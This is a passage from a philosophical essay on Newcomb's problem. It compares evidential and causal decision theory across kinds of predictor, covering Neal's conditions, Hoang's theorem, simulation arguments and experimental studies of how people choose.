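A second predictor who is right about 99 per cent of one-boxers and 99 per cent of two-boxers has the same overall accuracy. Facing her, EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. When accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. This gap is 0.99 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.98 for the skilled predictor and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for the one who always says "two boxes".

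At least one philosopher has made this sort of mistake about the real world. Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker's recollection that, when he first heard the puzzle, he thought one should obviously take both boxes. He assumed nearly everyone would do so, and so he wasn't puzzled that a predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time. He later accepted that he had been wrong about how people choose. If he had been right, the predictor's success would have given nobody a reason to take one box.

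Other puzzles require the same care. *The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a case by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher in which a predictor may have poisoned your apple. It calculates the expected values twice, first dividing the cases by whether the prediction is correct and then by whether the apple is poisoned. The two calculations should agree, and they do when both use probabilities conditional on what you do.

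Levi's objection is right about the puzzle as people often tell it, but the puzzle is easy to repair. Neal's *R*, which is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, measures the predictor's skill and not the popularity of each choice. *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a well-known LessWrong post, avoids the problem by giving the predictor's record for each choice. Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions, so everyone who took both boxes found the opaque one empty, and everyone who took only the opaque box found the million.

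The estimated reading is more complicated, because a chooser might see the results without knowing the method behind them. Suppose you know only that 990 two-boxers and 10 one-boxers all found the opaque box empty. If you start with a separate uniform prior for each group, the rule from the last section gives a probability of 1/12 that the next one-boxer will find the million, and 1/992 that the next two-boxer will. One-boxing is then worth about $83,000 and two-boxing about $2,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing even though no one-boxer has won anything. With this prior, nearly 500 one-boxers in total would have to find the box empty before EDT recommended two-boxing.

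It would be more sensible to give some initial credence to the idea that the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, and ten empty boxes in a row would then be strong evidence for it. But the example shows that two-boxing is the clear answer in Levi's case because you know the predictor's method, or have a good guess about it. The tally alone isn't enough when so few people have taken one box and the prize is so large.

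### Whether the record applies to you

Even an accurate figure for each group describes people in general, so to use it in your own decision, you have to assume that it holds for you. Neal states this assumption in (j) and (k), two of his conditions for a proper Newcomb problem.

Condition (j) lets participants ignore, while they deliberate, the possibility that they are wrong about the set-up or *R*, which in effect sets *q* to 1. The thresholds above show why this simplification is harmless at the usual stakes. A follower of EDT who has seen good evidence for the predictor will take one box whether *q* is 1 or 0.9. But with prizes of $2,000 and $1,000, rounding *q* up to 1 could change her choice.

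Condition (k) requires that nothing else you know makes the predictor's general accuracy inapplicable to you. Your own probability that the prediction is correct should be *R* given that you take one box, and also *R* given that you take both. The condition applies to everything you know. Neal's examples include that you live in Paris, that you have a headache, that you hated your decision theory course, and that you feel an initial inclination to take one box but want to think some more.

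Neal shows how the condition can fail with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99 per cent of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. Her classmates have just scoffed at another contestant for taking a single box. She takes both and finds the opaque box empty. The story makes fun of her, but Neal points out that she could have worked out beforehand that the box was empty. Cassandra evidently knows what philosophy students do, and so does the contestant. Cassandra's 99 per cent accuracy gives the student no reason to take one box, because for her the gap is practically zero.

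Neal then changes the story so that the student has only just started her course, was previously a military intelligence officer, and has no idea what her classmates think about the boxes. She could treat her own choice as a sign of what philosophy students generally do, and therefore of what Cassandra predicted. But she might reason that few philosophy students have her background, so Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of them and still have no skill at predicting someone like her, in which case condition (k) would fail again.

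EDT can still tell her to take only one box. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that she is too unusual for Cassandra's prediction to have anything to do with her choice. The remaining 10 per cent plays the same role as *q*, and 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 is still almost a hundred times the threshold. Neal's condition is strict because he wants to use *R* directly in the calculation. At these stakes, EDT recommends taking one box as long as the prediction might well apply to her. Neal also observes that a more accurate predictor leaves less room for such doubts. It is harder to believe that you are the one person in 10,000 whom Cassandra gets wrong than the one in ten.

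Randomising can break condition (k). In another of Neal's examples, half the participants use a random method that gives them a 0.8 probability of taking one box, and the other half use one that gives them a 0.2 probability. A predictor who can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee the random results, predicts one box for everyone in the first group and two for everyone in the second. She is right about 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers. Suppose you have settled on the 0.8 method. You can infer that she predicted one box for you, so the million is there whatever you take. She is then certain to be right if you take one box and wrong if you take both. The gap is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and you would do better to take both.

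Nozick avoided this by stipulating that the being leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to refusing the million to anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. He considers weakening condition (k) for people who randomise, so that only the overall probability of a correct prediction has to equal *R*. That preserves the 80 per cent figure, but Levi had shown that this kind of overall accuracy is insufficient for EDT.

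*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) already partly met condition (k), because the being's record includes predictions of your own past choices. If the being has predicted you well before, you have much less reason to think you are unusual than if it had predicted only strangers well.

### What the predictor knows that you don't

The philosophy student who knows what her classmates think has the same information as Cassandra, so Cassandra's forecast gives her no reason to take one box. Hoang (2020) turns this idea into a theorem in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*. He separates the part of a player, Alice, that forms beliefs from the part that decides, so Alice can be unsure what she will do, just as she can be unsure about anything else.

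In Hoang's version, Omega starts from the same prior as Alice and knows everything she knows, and possibly more. From these it calculates the probability that she will take one box. It then tosses a coin biased to land heads with that probability, and puts the million in the box if it does. If the probability is 70 per cent, for instance, there is a 70 per cent chance that the million is there.

Let *p* be Alice's own probability that she will take one box. She doesn't know Omega's forecast, but she has some idea of how far it might be from *p*. The variance σ² measures this, and is the average squared distance between the two. Hoang proves that the probability of the million is *p* + σ²/*p* given that she takes one box, and *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*) given that she takes both. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap:

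σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Alice should expect more money from one-boxing when this is at least as large as the small prize divided by the large one. Hoang calls this a counterfactual preference, but it is based on the same conditional expected values that EDT compares.

Suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, so *p* is 0.5. She expects Omega's extra information to move its forecast to either 0.9 or 0.1. Each is 0.4 away from *p*, so σ² is 0.16 and the gap is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. At the usual stakes, she should clearly take one box. If she instead expects a forecast of either 0.51 or 0.49, σ² is 0.0001 and the gap is 0.0004, so she should take both. The threshold is about 1.6 percentage points. She should take one box if she expects the forecast to move more than that, and both if she expects it to move less.

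If Omega knows no more than she does, its forecast has to equal *p*, σ² is zero, and she should take both boxes however accurate Omega appears. For example, if she and Omega are both 95 per cent sure that she will take both, the box will match her choice with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so Omega will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But its forecast contains nothing Alice didn't know, and the million is 5 per cent likely whichever choice she makes. At the other extreme, if she believes that Omega's forecast will be very close to 0 or 1, the gap approaches 1 and she should take one box. The theorem doesn't cover an Alice who is certain what she will do, because the probability of the million given a choice she has ruled out is undefined.

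The same formula covers doubt about whether Omega has any extra information. If Alice has credence *q* that it does, and otherwise expects its forecast to equal her own, the variance falls to *q* × σ² and the gap is also multiplied by *q*. In the example where the gap was 0.64, she should take one box if *q* is at least 0.16 per cent.

In Hoang's result, the gap depends on both Omega and Alice's prior about Omega. Two people facing the same predictor could reasonably choose differently if only one of them expects it to know much more about her than she does. The proof assumes that Omega has all of Alice's information, but a real predictor might have her brain scan and exam results without knowing what she thought about on the way to the boxes. Hoang expects that one-boxing would still look better the more such a predictor knew, but leaves the proof as an open problem.

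## What could explain the predictor's success

Hoang's Omega forecasts well because it knows things about Alice that she doesn't. A chooser who has only seen a predictor's record can't tell whether its successes come from such knowledge, from luck, or from a hidden lever under the table. For EDT, the explanation matters only if it changes the probability of the million given each choice. It matters more for CDT, because under some explanations, such as the lever, the choice affects what is in the box.

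### A small chance of influence

Let *c* be your credence that your choice itself settles what the opaque box contains when you open it. If it does, taking one box gets you $1,000,000 and taking both gets you $1,000. If it doesn't, the million is there with some probability *m* whichever you choose. CDT then gives these expected values:

One-boxing: *c* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *c*) × *m* × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: *c* × 1,000 + (1 − *c*) × (*m* × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

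The terms with *m* cancel, leaving one-boxing ahead by *c* × 1,000,000 − 1,000, so CDT recommends taking one box when *c* is above 0.001. Weber found this threshold for a being that might cheat, but the same calculation applies to any other way your choice could determine the contents.

A good record can raise *c* above the threshold. Suppose you start with a credence of 1 in 10,000 that the stranger is a conjuror who changes the contents to match each choice, and 1 in 1,000,000 that she is a perfect forecaster. The rest of your credence is that she is guessing, with an even chance of being right each time. At first *c* is 0.0001, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Each success halves the weight of guessing and leaves the other two weights unchanged. After three successes *c* is about 0.0008, and after the fourth it is about 0.0016, so CDT now recommends taking one box. After twenty successes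 you should be about 98 per cent sure that she is a conjuror. Further successes would raise this to no more than about 99 per cent.

This suggests why one-boxing could appeal to so many people even if CDT is right. Readers are told that the contents of the boxes can't change, but a reader who still feels, even faintly, that her choice might make a difference has a causal reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The title of Ninan's 2006 paper, *Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem*, fits this explanation well. The explanation can't cover everyone, since a committed follower of EDT would take one box even if she were certain that her choice had no effect.

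### Tricks and repeated games

mwengler suspected Omega of a conjuror's trick, which would give CDT a reason to take one box. Some philosophers have taken the possibility of influence seriously even for choosers who have been told that the prediction is in the past. Neal reports that McKay wondered in 2004 whether someone facing an apparent Newcomb problem might still have reason to believe that she could influence what the predictor had apparently already done. McKay decided that causation backwards in time raised too many new problems and considered cheating instead. That seems the right order of suspicion. We know that people cheat, and we have no confirmed case of an effect that came before its cause.

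Playing more than once also gives someone who follows CDT a reason to take one box. If the predictor expects you to repeat your last choice, leaving $1,000 behind today causes $1 million to be in tomorrow's box, even though it can't affect what is already in today's. Neal excludes this by specifying that only the money from a single round matters.

### Influence on the past

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tried to describe a physically plausible world in which a choice influences an earlier prediction. In his story, you find two open boxes. One contains a cheque for £1,000 and the other looks empty. A note explains that the second box contains a cheque too small to see, made out for either £1,000,000 or nothing. You have one minute to take the £1,000 cheque before it burns. The writers of the note claim to be infallible, and to have made the tiny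 cheque out for £1,000,000 only if they foresaw that you would leave the £1,000 cheque.

You decide that your younger sister is playing a joke on you. You take the £1,000, and the bank gives you nothing for the other box. That evening your sister denies any involvement. Over the following months, thousands of people report the same game. Everyone who took the £1,000 got nothing more, and everyone who let it burn received a million. Physicists receive letters, signed "the dwarfs", that suggest experiments and correctly describe the results.

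The dwarfs are far smaller than any particle in a human body. They can measure those particles precisely enough to predict human behaviour up to 24 hours ahead, much as we predict the motion of the planets. They write the tiny cheque almost a day before you choose. Schmidt sets this in a universe that obeys classical, deterministic physics, so nothing has to travel back in time.

The story is a good example of the estimated reading. At the start, a joke is a much better explanation than a predictor, so taking the £1,000 is reasonable. By the next birthday the evidence has changed, and the player has to decide how to interpret it.

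Schmidt argues that the player's choice now influences what the dwarfs wrote the day before, in the sense of "influence" that someone living through these events would naturally use. He thinks that a player who leaves the £1,000 so that the million *will have been* there believes, in a practical sense, that he can affect the past. But a follower of EDT would leave the £1,000 because doing so is evidence that the million is there, so the decision doesn't show that the player believes in backward causation. Neal finds no backward causation in the story, in what he considers the ordinary sense of the term.

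Schmidt seems to have in mind the relation that Leslie (1991) calls "quasi-causing". Leslie imagines having an exact double in the other half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever he does. He can then make sure that a bird dies there by throwing a stone here. He agrees that this isn't true causation, but considers it just as good for getting things done.

If quasi-causing counts as influence, *c* is close to 1 in Schmidt's story and CDT recommends leaving the £1,000. If only ordinary causation counts, *c* is close to 0 and CDT recommends taking it. Knowing everything about the dwarfs' instruments wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the word "influence" should cover. A chooser can learn from evidence how the predictor works, but she also needs a view about causation to assign a value to *c*.

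### Mackie's argument that the case cannot occur

Mackie went through the possible explanations in 1977 and concluded that no conceivable situation meets the whole of the puzzle's intended specification. This table gives his cases as Wikipedia's article on the puzzle describes them, with the last three combined:

| How the predictor succeeds | What you should do |
|---|---|
| A trapdoor removes the million if you reach for both boxes | Take one box |
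| Your choice affects the past | Take one box |
| She learns from your choices in earlier rounds | Take one box |
| She reads your character, which you can shape beforehand | Become someone who takes one box |
| She reads your character, but you can fool her | Look like a one-boxer, then take both |
| She hypnotises people into doing what she predicted | Take both if you could, but you can't choose |
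| She reads a character that completely fixes your choice | No advice can make a difference |
| She was lucky, or she uses hypnosis or psychology that a few people can escape | Take both boxes |

The puzzle is supposed to combine a predictor you can rely on, a box that your choice can't affect, and a choice that is still open while you deliberate. Each explanation in the table seems to rule out one of these. If there is a trapdoor, your choice affects the box. If the predictor reads your character infallibly, your choice isn't open. If its record was luck, you can't rely on it today.

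The rows about character also show that what you should do depends on when you ask. The same article describes Simon Burgess's proposal to divide the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has collected her information. In the first stage you can still influence the prediction, so you should commit yourself to taking one box. In the second stage you should take both, but if you didn't commit earlier, the million is probably already lost. All of this is consistent with CDT, because committing early causes a better prediction. But it doesn't settle what to do if you first hear about the boxes when they are already on the table.

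Mackie's argument works by elimination, so it depends on his list, and the last row is doubtful. There he treats the predictor's skill as not applying to someone who can escape a nearly correct psychology. But if the psychology is right about three people in four and you don't know which group you are in, you still have good reason to expect a match, even though your choice is open and the box can't change. Mackie was writing about a highly accurate predictor, whereas EDT and CDT already disagree when *R* is just above 0.5005.

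thiagovscoelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, has an argument that would apply to modest predictors too. The philosopher Terence Horgan had described the chooser as knowing that the prediction will match, or very probably match, without relying on any evidence about what she will choose. thiagovscoelho denies that anyone could know this. You could know both the prediction and the choice and compare them, but then you would be relying on evidence about the choice. Or you could know of some mechanism that links the two. If the mechanism bypasses your deliberation, you have no real decision to make. If it leaves your deliberation free to change the outcome, thiagovscoelho thinks you can no longer be confident of a match.

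The last step seems wrong, because we often know that two things probably match without knowing what either of them is. For example, you can be confident that two sealed copies of today's newspaper have the same headline before reading either. A mechanism can also leave your deliberation free while making a match likely, if people who deliberate freely tend to reach different conclusions depending on their background. Whether anyone could build a predictor on this basis is a practical question.

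### Bermúdez's challenge

José Luis Bermúdez was not convinced that Mackie had covered every conceivable case, but saw little point in inventing ever stranger explanations of the predictor's powers. In 2018 he instead examined everyday situations that philosophers had compared to Newcomb's problem, and argued that none of them is an instance of it.

His main tool for cases like Nozick's gene was the "tickle defence". Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that an inherited lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. EDT would seem to recommend giving up smoking, even though this would bring no benefit. But the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and you already know whether you feel that desire, or "tickle". Once you have taken it into account, lighting a cigarette gives you no further evidence about the lesion. EDT can then recommend smoking if you enjoy it, as CDT does.

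Other philosophers had replied that people don't always know their own motives. As thiagovscoelho explains, Bermúdez answered that a chooser who faces Newcomb's problem must be able to work out both recommendations herself. To do that, she has to know how much she values each outcome, which includes knowing that she would like to smoke, so a chooser who doesn't know this isn't in the dilemma.

Bermúdez also rejected the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners must separately decide whether to betray each other. Some philosophers had suggested that if the prisoners reason alike, each can treat his own choice as evidence of the other's. Bermúdez replied that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma must choose independently, so adding this assumption changes the problem. He similarly doubted that people generally take their own votes as a sign of how many like-minded people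 will turn out.

He ended by challenging his opponents to produce a fully described decision problem in which EDT and CDT really conflict. They would also have to explain convincingly how a rational chooser could come to have the probabilities that the conflict requires, a step that the stipulated reading skips.

### Predicting from categories

Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories and relies on the fact that most habits and opinions vary between groups. One category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are less than 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. The method requires that these people favour one choice, but it doesn't require anyone to know why.

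His first numerical example has two groups. Out of every 1,000 people, they would choose like this:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First group (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Second group (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor expects everyone to do what most of their group does, she is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers, or 73 per cent, and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, or 89 per cent. Neal wants her to be equally good at predicting both. She can do this by predicting one-boxing for the whole second group and for a randomly selected 13.9 per cent of the first. She is then right about 77 per cent of each, the best she can do while keeping the two figures equal.

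Some populations allow a much better score. If all the one-boxers belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 40 per cent of that group take one box, the predictor can reach 94 per cent. She must predict one-boxing for nearly everyone in the group to do this, even though most of them will take both boxes.

She also has to find out how each group behaves. Neal doubts that asking people would work, because what they say about an imaginary million may differ from what they would do with a real one. So she recruits a sample from each group and tells them they are in a genuine Newcomb problem with a predictor of a certain accuracy. Since she can't predict anyone yet, she fakes the evidence, perhaps by bribing people to say she predicted them correctly. If the results show that she couldn't achieve the accuracy she claimed, she starts again with a new sample and a lower claim.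 Eventually she should find an accuracy that she can achieve when people believe she has it.

Neal thinks practical, ethical and financial obstacles make it unlikely that anyone will ever do this. But it requires no alien, supernatural power or new technology, so it answers Mackie's objection for modestly accurate predictors.

Neal's scheme is less reassuring for someone who has to estimate whether the predictor is genuine. People in the early samples see an impressive but false record, and later participants see a similar record that is true. A participant who knew of the scheme couldn't tell from the record alone which stage she was in. Neal suggests that the predictor might offer later participants some guarantee of authenticity, but doesn't specify one.

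### What a participant could reasonably believe

Bermúdez also asked how a rational chooser could come to have the right probabilities. Neal answers that she has to be ignorant of certain things. Cassandra's philosophy student already knew too much about her own group for her choice to be evidence about it. But if the categories depend on something like brain volume or a gene variant, a chooser may not know which one she belongs to. Her choice is then evidence about her category, and the 77 per cent figure applies to her.

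Neal also calculates how accurate you should expect the predictor to be if you know your category but not how the people in it tend to choose. If nothing else distinguishes the categories, a predictor that is 70 per cent accurate overall is also 70 per cent accurate from your point of view. If you know that one category contains 80 per cent of the population, the figure is about 72 per cent for people in the large category and 63 per cent for those in the small one.

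Strong opinions about your category can further distort your estimate of the predictor's accuracy. In Neal's most extreme example, someone in the small category should think the predictor 77 per cent likely to be right if she takes one box, but only 29 per cent likely if she takes both. Neal doesn't count this as a proper Newcomb problem, but the probability of the million is still about 6 percentage points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. At the usual stakes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever that difference exceeds a tenth of a point, so EDT and CDT can still disagree when participants know quite a lot about themselves.

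### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal thinks that a participant in this scheme should take both boxes. The figures from his two-group example show why someone might agree. The predictor treats everyone in a group alike, apart from her random selection, so one-boxers and two-boxers in the same group are equally likely to find the million. Their average winnings are:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
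| First group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each group, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than people who take one. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them belong to the second group, where everybody gets the million, and taking one box wouldn't move you into that group.

A follower of EDT can reply that you don't know which group you are in, and that your choice is good evidence about it. The probability that you are in the second group is 73 per cent if you take one box and 11 per cent if you take both. CDT's defenders accept these figures but deny that they give you a reason to take one box, just as the son in Nozick's example has no reason to take up baseball to avoid having a gene.

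Neal tries to resolve the deadlock with a version in which the predictor works out what most people in a population would do and fills everybody's box accordingly, without examining anyone individually. Suppose you are a typical resident of Toronto and know that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the city's adults would take one box, and you initially consider the two equally likely. Your choice has a 0.8 probability of matching the majority's, so if you take one box, you have a 0.8 probability of finding the million. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. But either everybody in the city finds the million or nobody does, and in both cases the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

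One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. The question doesn't apply in Toronto, because the two-boxers there are richer. I expect some one-boxers would give up at this point, but the example doesn't settle the standard problem, where one-boxers leave richer on average.

Neal also describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who read different books, attend different churches and eat different food. The predictor somehow uses these differences to predict choices with 80 per cent accuracy. You don't know whether your choice reflects your reading, your relatives or the sermons you heard as a child. Neal argues that if you knew the exact causal connections, you would clearly take both boxes, whatever the connections were, so you should also take both when you don't know them. He suspects that people find this hard to accept because the connections are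 too numerous to picture.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of argument. Your choice is evidence of what is in the box before you learn the connections, but not afterwards. According to EDT, this difference is relevant, so the same choice need not be right in both situations, and assuming otherwise assumes that EDT is false. Ahmed's reply protects EDT from contradiction, but EDT still recommends a choice that you know you would abandon once you learned how the predictor worked, whatever the explanation was.

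### Being the simulation

A predictor can't be almost perfect just by sorting people into categories, because your choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes back to you or whether your pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that to be right 99.99 per cent of the time, the predictor would have to measure your brain in great detail and simulate your thoughts before you reach the boxes. He doubts that this will ever be practical, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy.

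Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is itself conscious. It would then have the same thoughts as you, and while you were deliberating you couldn't tell whether you were the person or the simulation. If you are the person, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of ½, so CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

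½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, as does EDT. If *s* is your credence that you are the simulation, CDT favours one-boxing whenever *s* is above 1/1,001, almost the same threshold as for trickery.

The argument depends on the simulation caring what happens to the person. A simulation that cared only about itself would have nothing to gain from either choice, since the predictor will presumably switch it off whatever it decides. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a simulation that has your thoughts and can't be sure it isn't you. The argument also depends on his view that simulations can have experiences. If they can't, you know you aren't one, and Neal would treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes. If the predictor runs several imperfect simulations, he finds that choosing at random can be best.

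For someone who estimates, the predictor's accuracy does matter to CDT, because it is evidence about how she works. A score of 77 per cent could easily come from statistics about groups, which favours taking both boxes. A score of 99.99 per cent is evidence of simulation or a trapdoor, either of which favours taking one. So a CDT follower could reasonably switch from two boxes to one as the predictor's accuracy rises. Nozick suspected that people would switch this way, and on the estimated reading they can do so without abandoning CDT.

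### Two games or one

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions. In their account, the one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, and the two-boxer, whom they call Realist, disagree about which probabilities the chooser controls and which the predictor controls.

Fearful thinks the predictor controls how the prediction depends on the choice. For instance, she may have arranged for the two to match 90 per cent of the time. You then control only the probability that you will take one box, and your best strategy is to make it 1. Realist thinks the predictor controls only the probability of each prediction, and that you can choose independently of what she predicted. In that game, your best strategy is to take both boxes.

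Wolpert and Benford prove that you can't play both games at once, unless you are certain to make one particular choice. Suppose the prediction matches your choice 90 per cent of the time, and you are equally likely to take one box or both. You then take one box 90 per cent of the time when she predicted one box, but only 10 per cent of the time when she predicted both. Realist requires your choice to be independent of the prediction, and here it isn't. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant to the paradox. They conclude that the puzzle has no answer until its author says which game the chooser is playing.

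In another version, the predictor "predicts" after you have chosen, and could even watch you choose. The mathematics contains no reference to time, so it stays the same. Fearful now worries that the predictor will see his choice, and Realist assumes that he can hide it completely.

Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the feature that defines the problem, the predictor's skill. If the choice is statistically independent of the prediction, the predictor has no skill. A two-boxer can accept that the prediction and her choice usually match, as they do in the Norwegian and Italian town, and still deny that her choice *causes* the prediction. CDT requires only causal independence, not statistical independence.

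I think Neal is right about this. Wolpert and Benford count it as an advantage that their solution doesn't need the idea of causation, but causation is what the two sides disagree about. It also separates the original puzzle from their reversed version, where the predictor watches you choose and CDT recommends taking one box, although the probabilities are the same. Their conclusion that the puzzle is incomplete is more persuasive if it means that the puzzle's author hasn't explained how the predictor works, since those details can change CDT's answer.

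### Keeping "no influence" while judging the record

An author could stipulate only that your choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, and leave you to judge the predictor from her record. This is consistent, and close to what Nozick did. He set aside influence on the past but based the chooser's confidence on the being's earlier successes.

But the stipulation changes how you should interpret the record. In the earlier example, after twenty successes you were about 98 per cent sure that the stranger was a conjuror and only about 1 per cent sure that she was a genuine forecaster. If you know for certain that nobody can alter the boxes, you can rule out conjuring, and luck is the only other explanation. Your credence that she is genuine then rises to about 51 per cent, although she has made no new predictions. So if you estimated *q* while allowing for tricks, you can't then set *c* to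 zero and keep the same *q*.

Whoever writes the thought experiment must also decide whether the stipulation that your choice doesn't affect the box's contents covers simulation. If you might be the predictor's simulation, your choice might determine whether the box is filled. Stipulating that your choice has no effect amounts to telling you that you are the real person, and CDT then again recommends taking both boxes, even if the predictor is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

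In real life, nobody can simply stipulate that *c* is zero. Even if you inspected the table, sealed the box and had a friend guard it overnight, under CDT you should take both boxes only if you were more than 99.9 per cent sure that you had ruled out every trick. If the opaque box held $10,000 instead of $1,000,000, that threshold would fall to 90 per cent. Under EDT, you should still take one box from a predictor with Neal's 77 per cent accuracy, so the smaller prize would make it easier to stage a real disagreement between the two theories.

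## Whether people accept the premises they are told to accept

Participants in a Newcomb's problem experiment may not believe the experimenter who tells them that the predictor is accurate and that nobody will touch the boxes again. Neal still counts an experiment as a proper Newcomb problem if a few participants have odd beliefs about the set-up, as long as most believe what they should.

If most people don't accept the premises of a thought experiment, their choices show how they would handle a different problem that they find more believable. Psychologists have often found that people depart from models of ideal reasoning, as Stanovich and West (1999) point out. A participant who has replaced the stated problem with another can depart from the model without reasoning badly.

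### Early experiments

In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson gave Newcomb's problem to 19 people, and all but two took one box. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (2024), Greene, Latham and colleagues doubt these participants understood that their choice had no effect on the prediction.

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky tried to make the premise clearer by replacing the mysterious being in Newcomb's problem with a fictitious computer program that predicted choices from an existing database. Of their 40 participants, 26 (65 per cent) took one box and 14 took both. With so few people, the true share of one-boxers could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 per cent.

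Shafir and Tversky thought that people had no reason to take only one box if their choice couldn't affect the prediction. They attributed participants' one-box choices to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence something without believing that they can. If this explanation is right, asking participants whether their choice affects the box would not detect such thinking, because they would sincerely answer no.

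They also thought that people often fail to work through each possibility when they are uncertain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, many players betray the other player when they know what he did, whether he betrayed them or cooperated, but cooperate when they don't know. Their paper *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests that someone can have a good but different reason for choosing the same option in each case, and so lack a clear reason when she doesn't know which case she is in. A one-boxer might accept everything she has been told about the predictor but never ask what she would do if the box were full, or if it were empty. Neal hopes that describing exactly how the predictor works makes this less likely.

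### Two versions with opposite results

Greene and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants imagined being on a game show. The host offers them $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether they will take it, and if it predicted that they would refuse, $1 million has gone into their bank account. The machine has made 2 million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

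In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the money. In the second, only 31 of 92 did.

The researchers had changed three things. They added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects before you arrive. They recruited people through a different website. They also changed the questions that checked whether participants had understood the story. The first group had to say what they would receive if the machine was right, and the second group also had to consider what would happen if it was wrong.

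Greene and colleagues think these extra questions made most of the difference, since Shafir and Tversky had used a similar explanation of the predictor and most of their participants still took one box. They suspect that people who hear about a very strong correlation tend to treat it as cause and effect, even if they wouldn't say so, and that thinking about a wrong prediction reminds them that the money is either in the account or not. This is plausible, but the experiment changed three things at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

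Asking what happens when the machine is wrong could also have made people doubt its accuracy. This explanation seems less likely because, with these prizes, even someone who strongly doubts the machine should refuse the $1,000 according to EDT. But participants may not have worked this out. The researchers checked whether participants knew the payoffs, which doesn't show whether they believed in the machine. They also excluded about 71 per cent of the people in each experiment, so the results mostly leave open how less careful readers would choose.

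Another question in the same experiments gives some evidence of whether participants believed the machine could predict their choices. Participants imagined waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer who trusts the machine should hope to learn that she refused the $1,000, because she would then almost certainly have $1 million. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000.

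Greene and colleagues conclude that ordinary two-boxers don't distinguish between a good choice and good news. Disbelief in the machine could produce the same answers, since taking the money would then just mean being $1,000 richer, but only if participants were more than 99.9 per cent sure that the machine was useless. It seems more likely that most people just repeated their earlier answer.

### Measuring belief in the predictor

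Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, asked participants how accurate they thought the predictor was. They ran four studies with 1,305 people in total. In the paid versions, one box held $1 and the other held either $3 or nothing. Some participants were told that an AI system had predicted their choice, and others that a random device had determined the contents. Nobody was told how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions.

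The third study used imagined situations instead of boxes. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will go to an interview elsewhere. Declining the other interview is the equivalent of taking one box. These are the shares who took one box or did the equivalent:

| | No predictor | AI predictor | Human predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 26% | 41% | – |
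| Second study (601 people) | 15% | 42–45% | – |
| Third study (303 people) | 11% | 27% | 37% |

Mentioning a predictor clearly made a difference. But even without a predictor, 11 to 26 per cent of choices were for one box, although neither EDT nor CDT gives any reason to leave the extra money in that case. So some of the people who chose one box when facing the AI had probably also misunderstood the task or chosen carelessly.

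In the second study, participants made their choice and then, before seeing the result, estimated how often the AI would correctly predict it. The average estimate was about 62 per cent for the AI and about 50 per cent for the random device. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so believing in the AI's ability didn't by itself explain who took one box.

At these stakes, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the AI's accuracy is above two thirds, so 62 per cent isn't enough. At 62 per cent, one-boxing is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86, and two-boxing is worth 0.38 × $3 + $1 = $2.14. Some participants no doubt gave higher estimates than the average, but if EDT explained the choices, the one-boxers should have been noticeably more confident in the AI than the two-boxers.

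Ninan's explanation, that people faintly suspect their choice might affect the contents, doesn't fit easily either. With $1 and $3, CDT recommends taking one box only if people think the probability of such an effect is above 33 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

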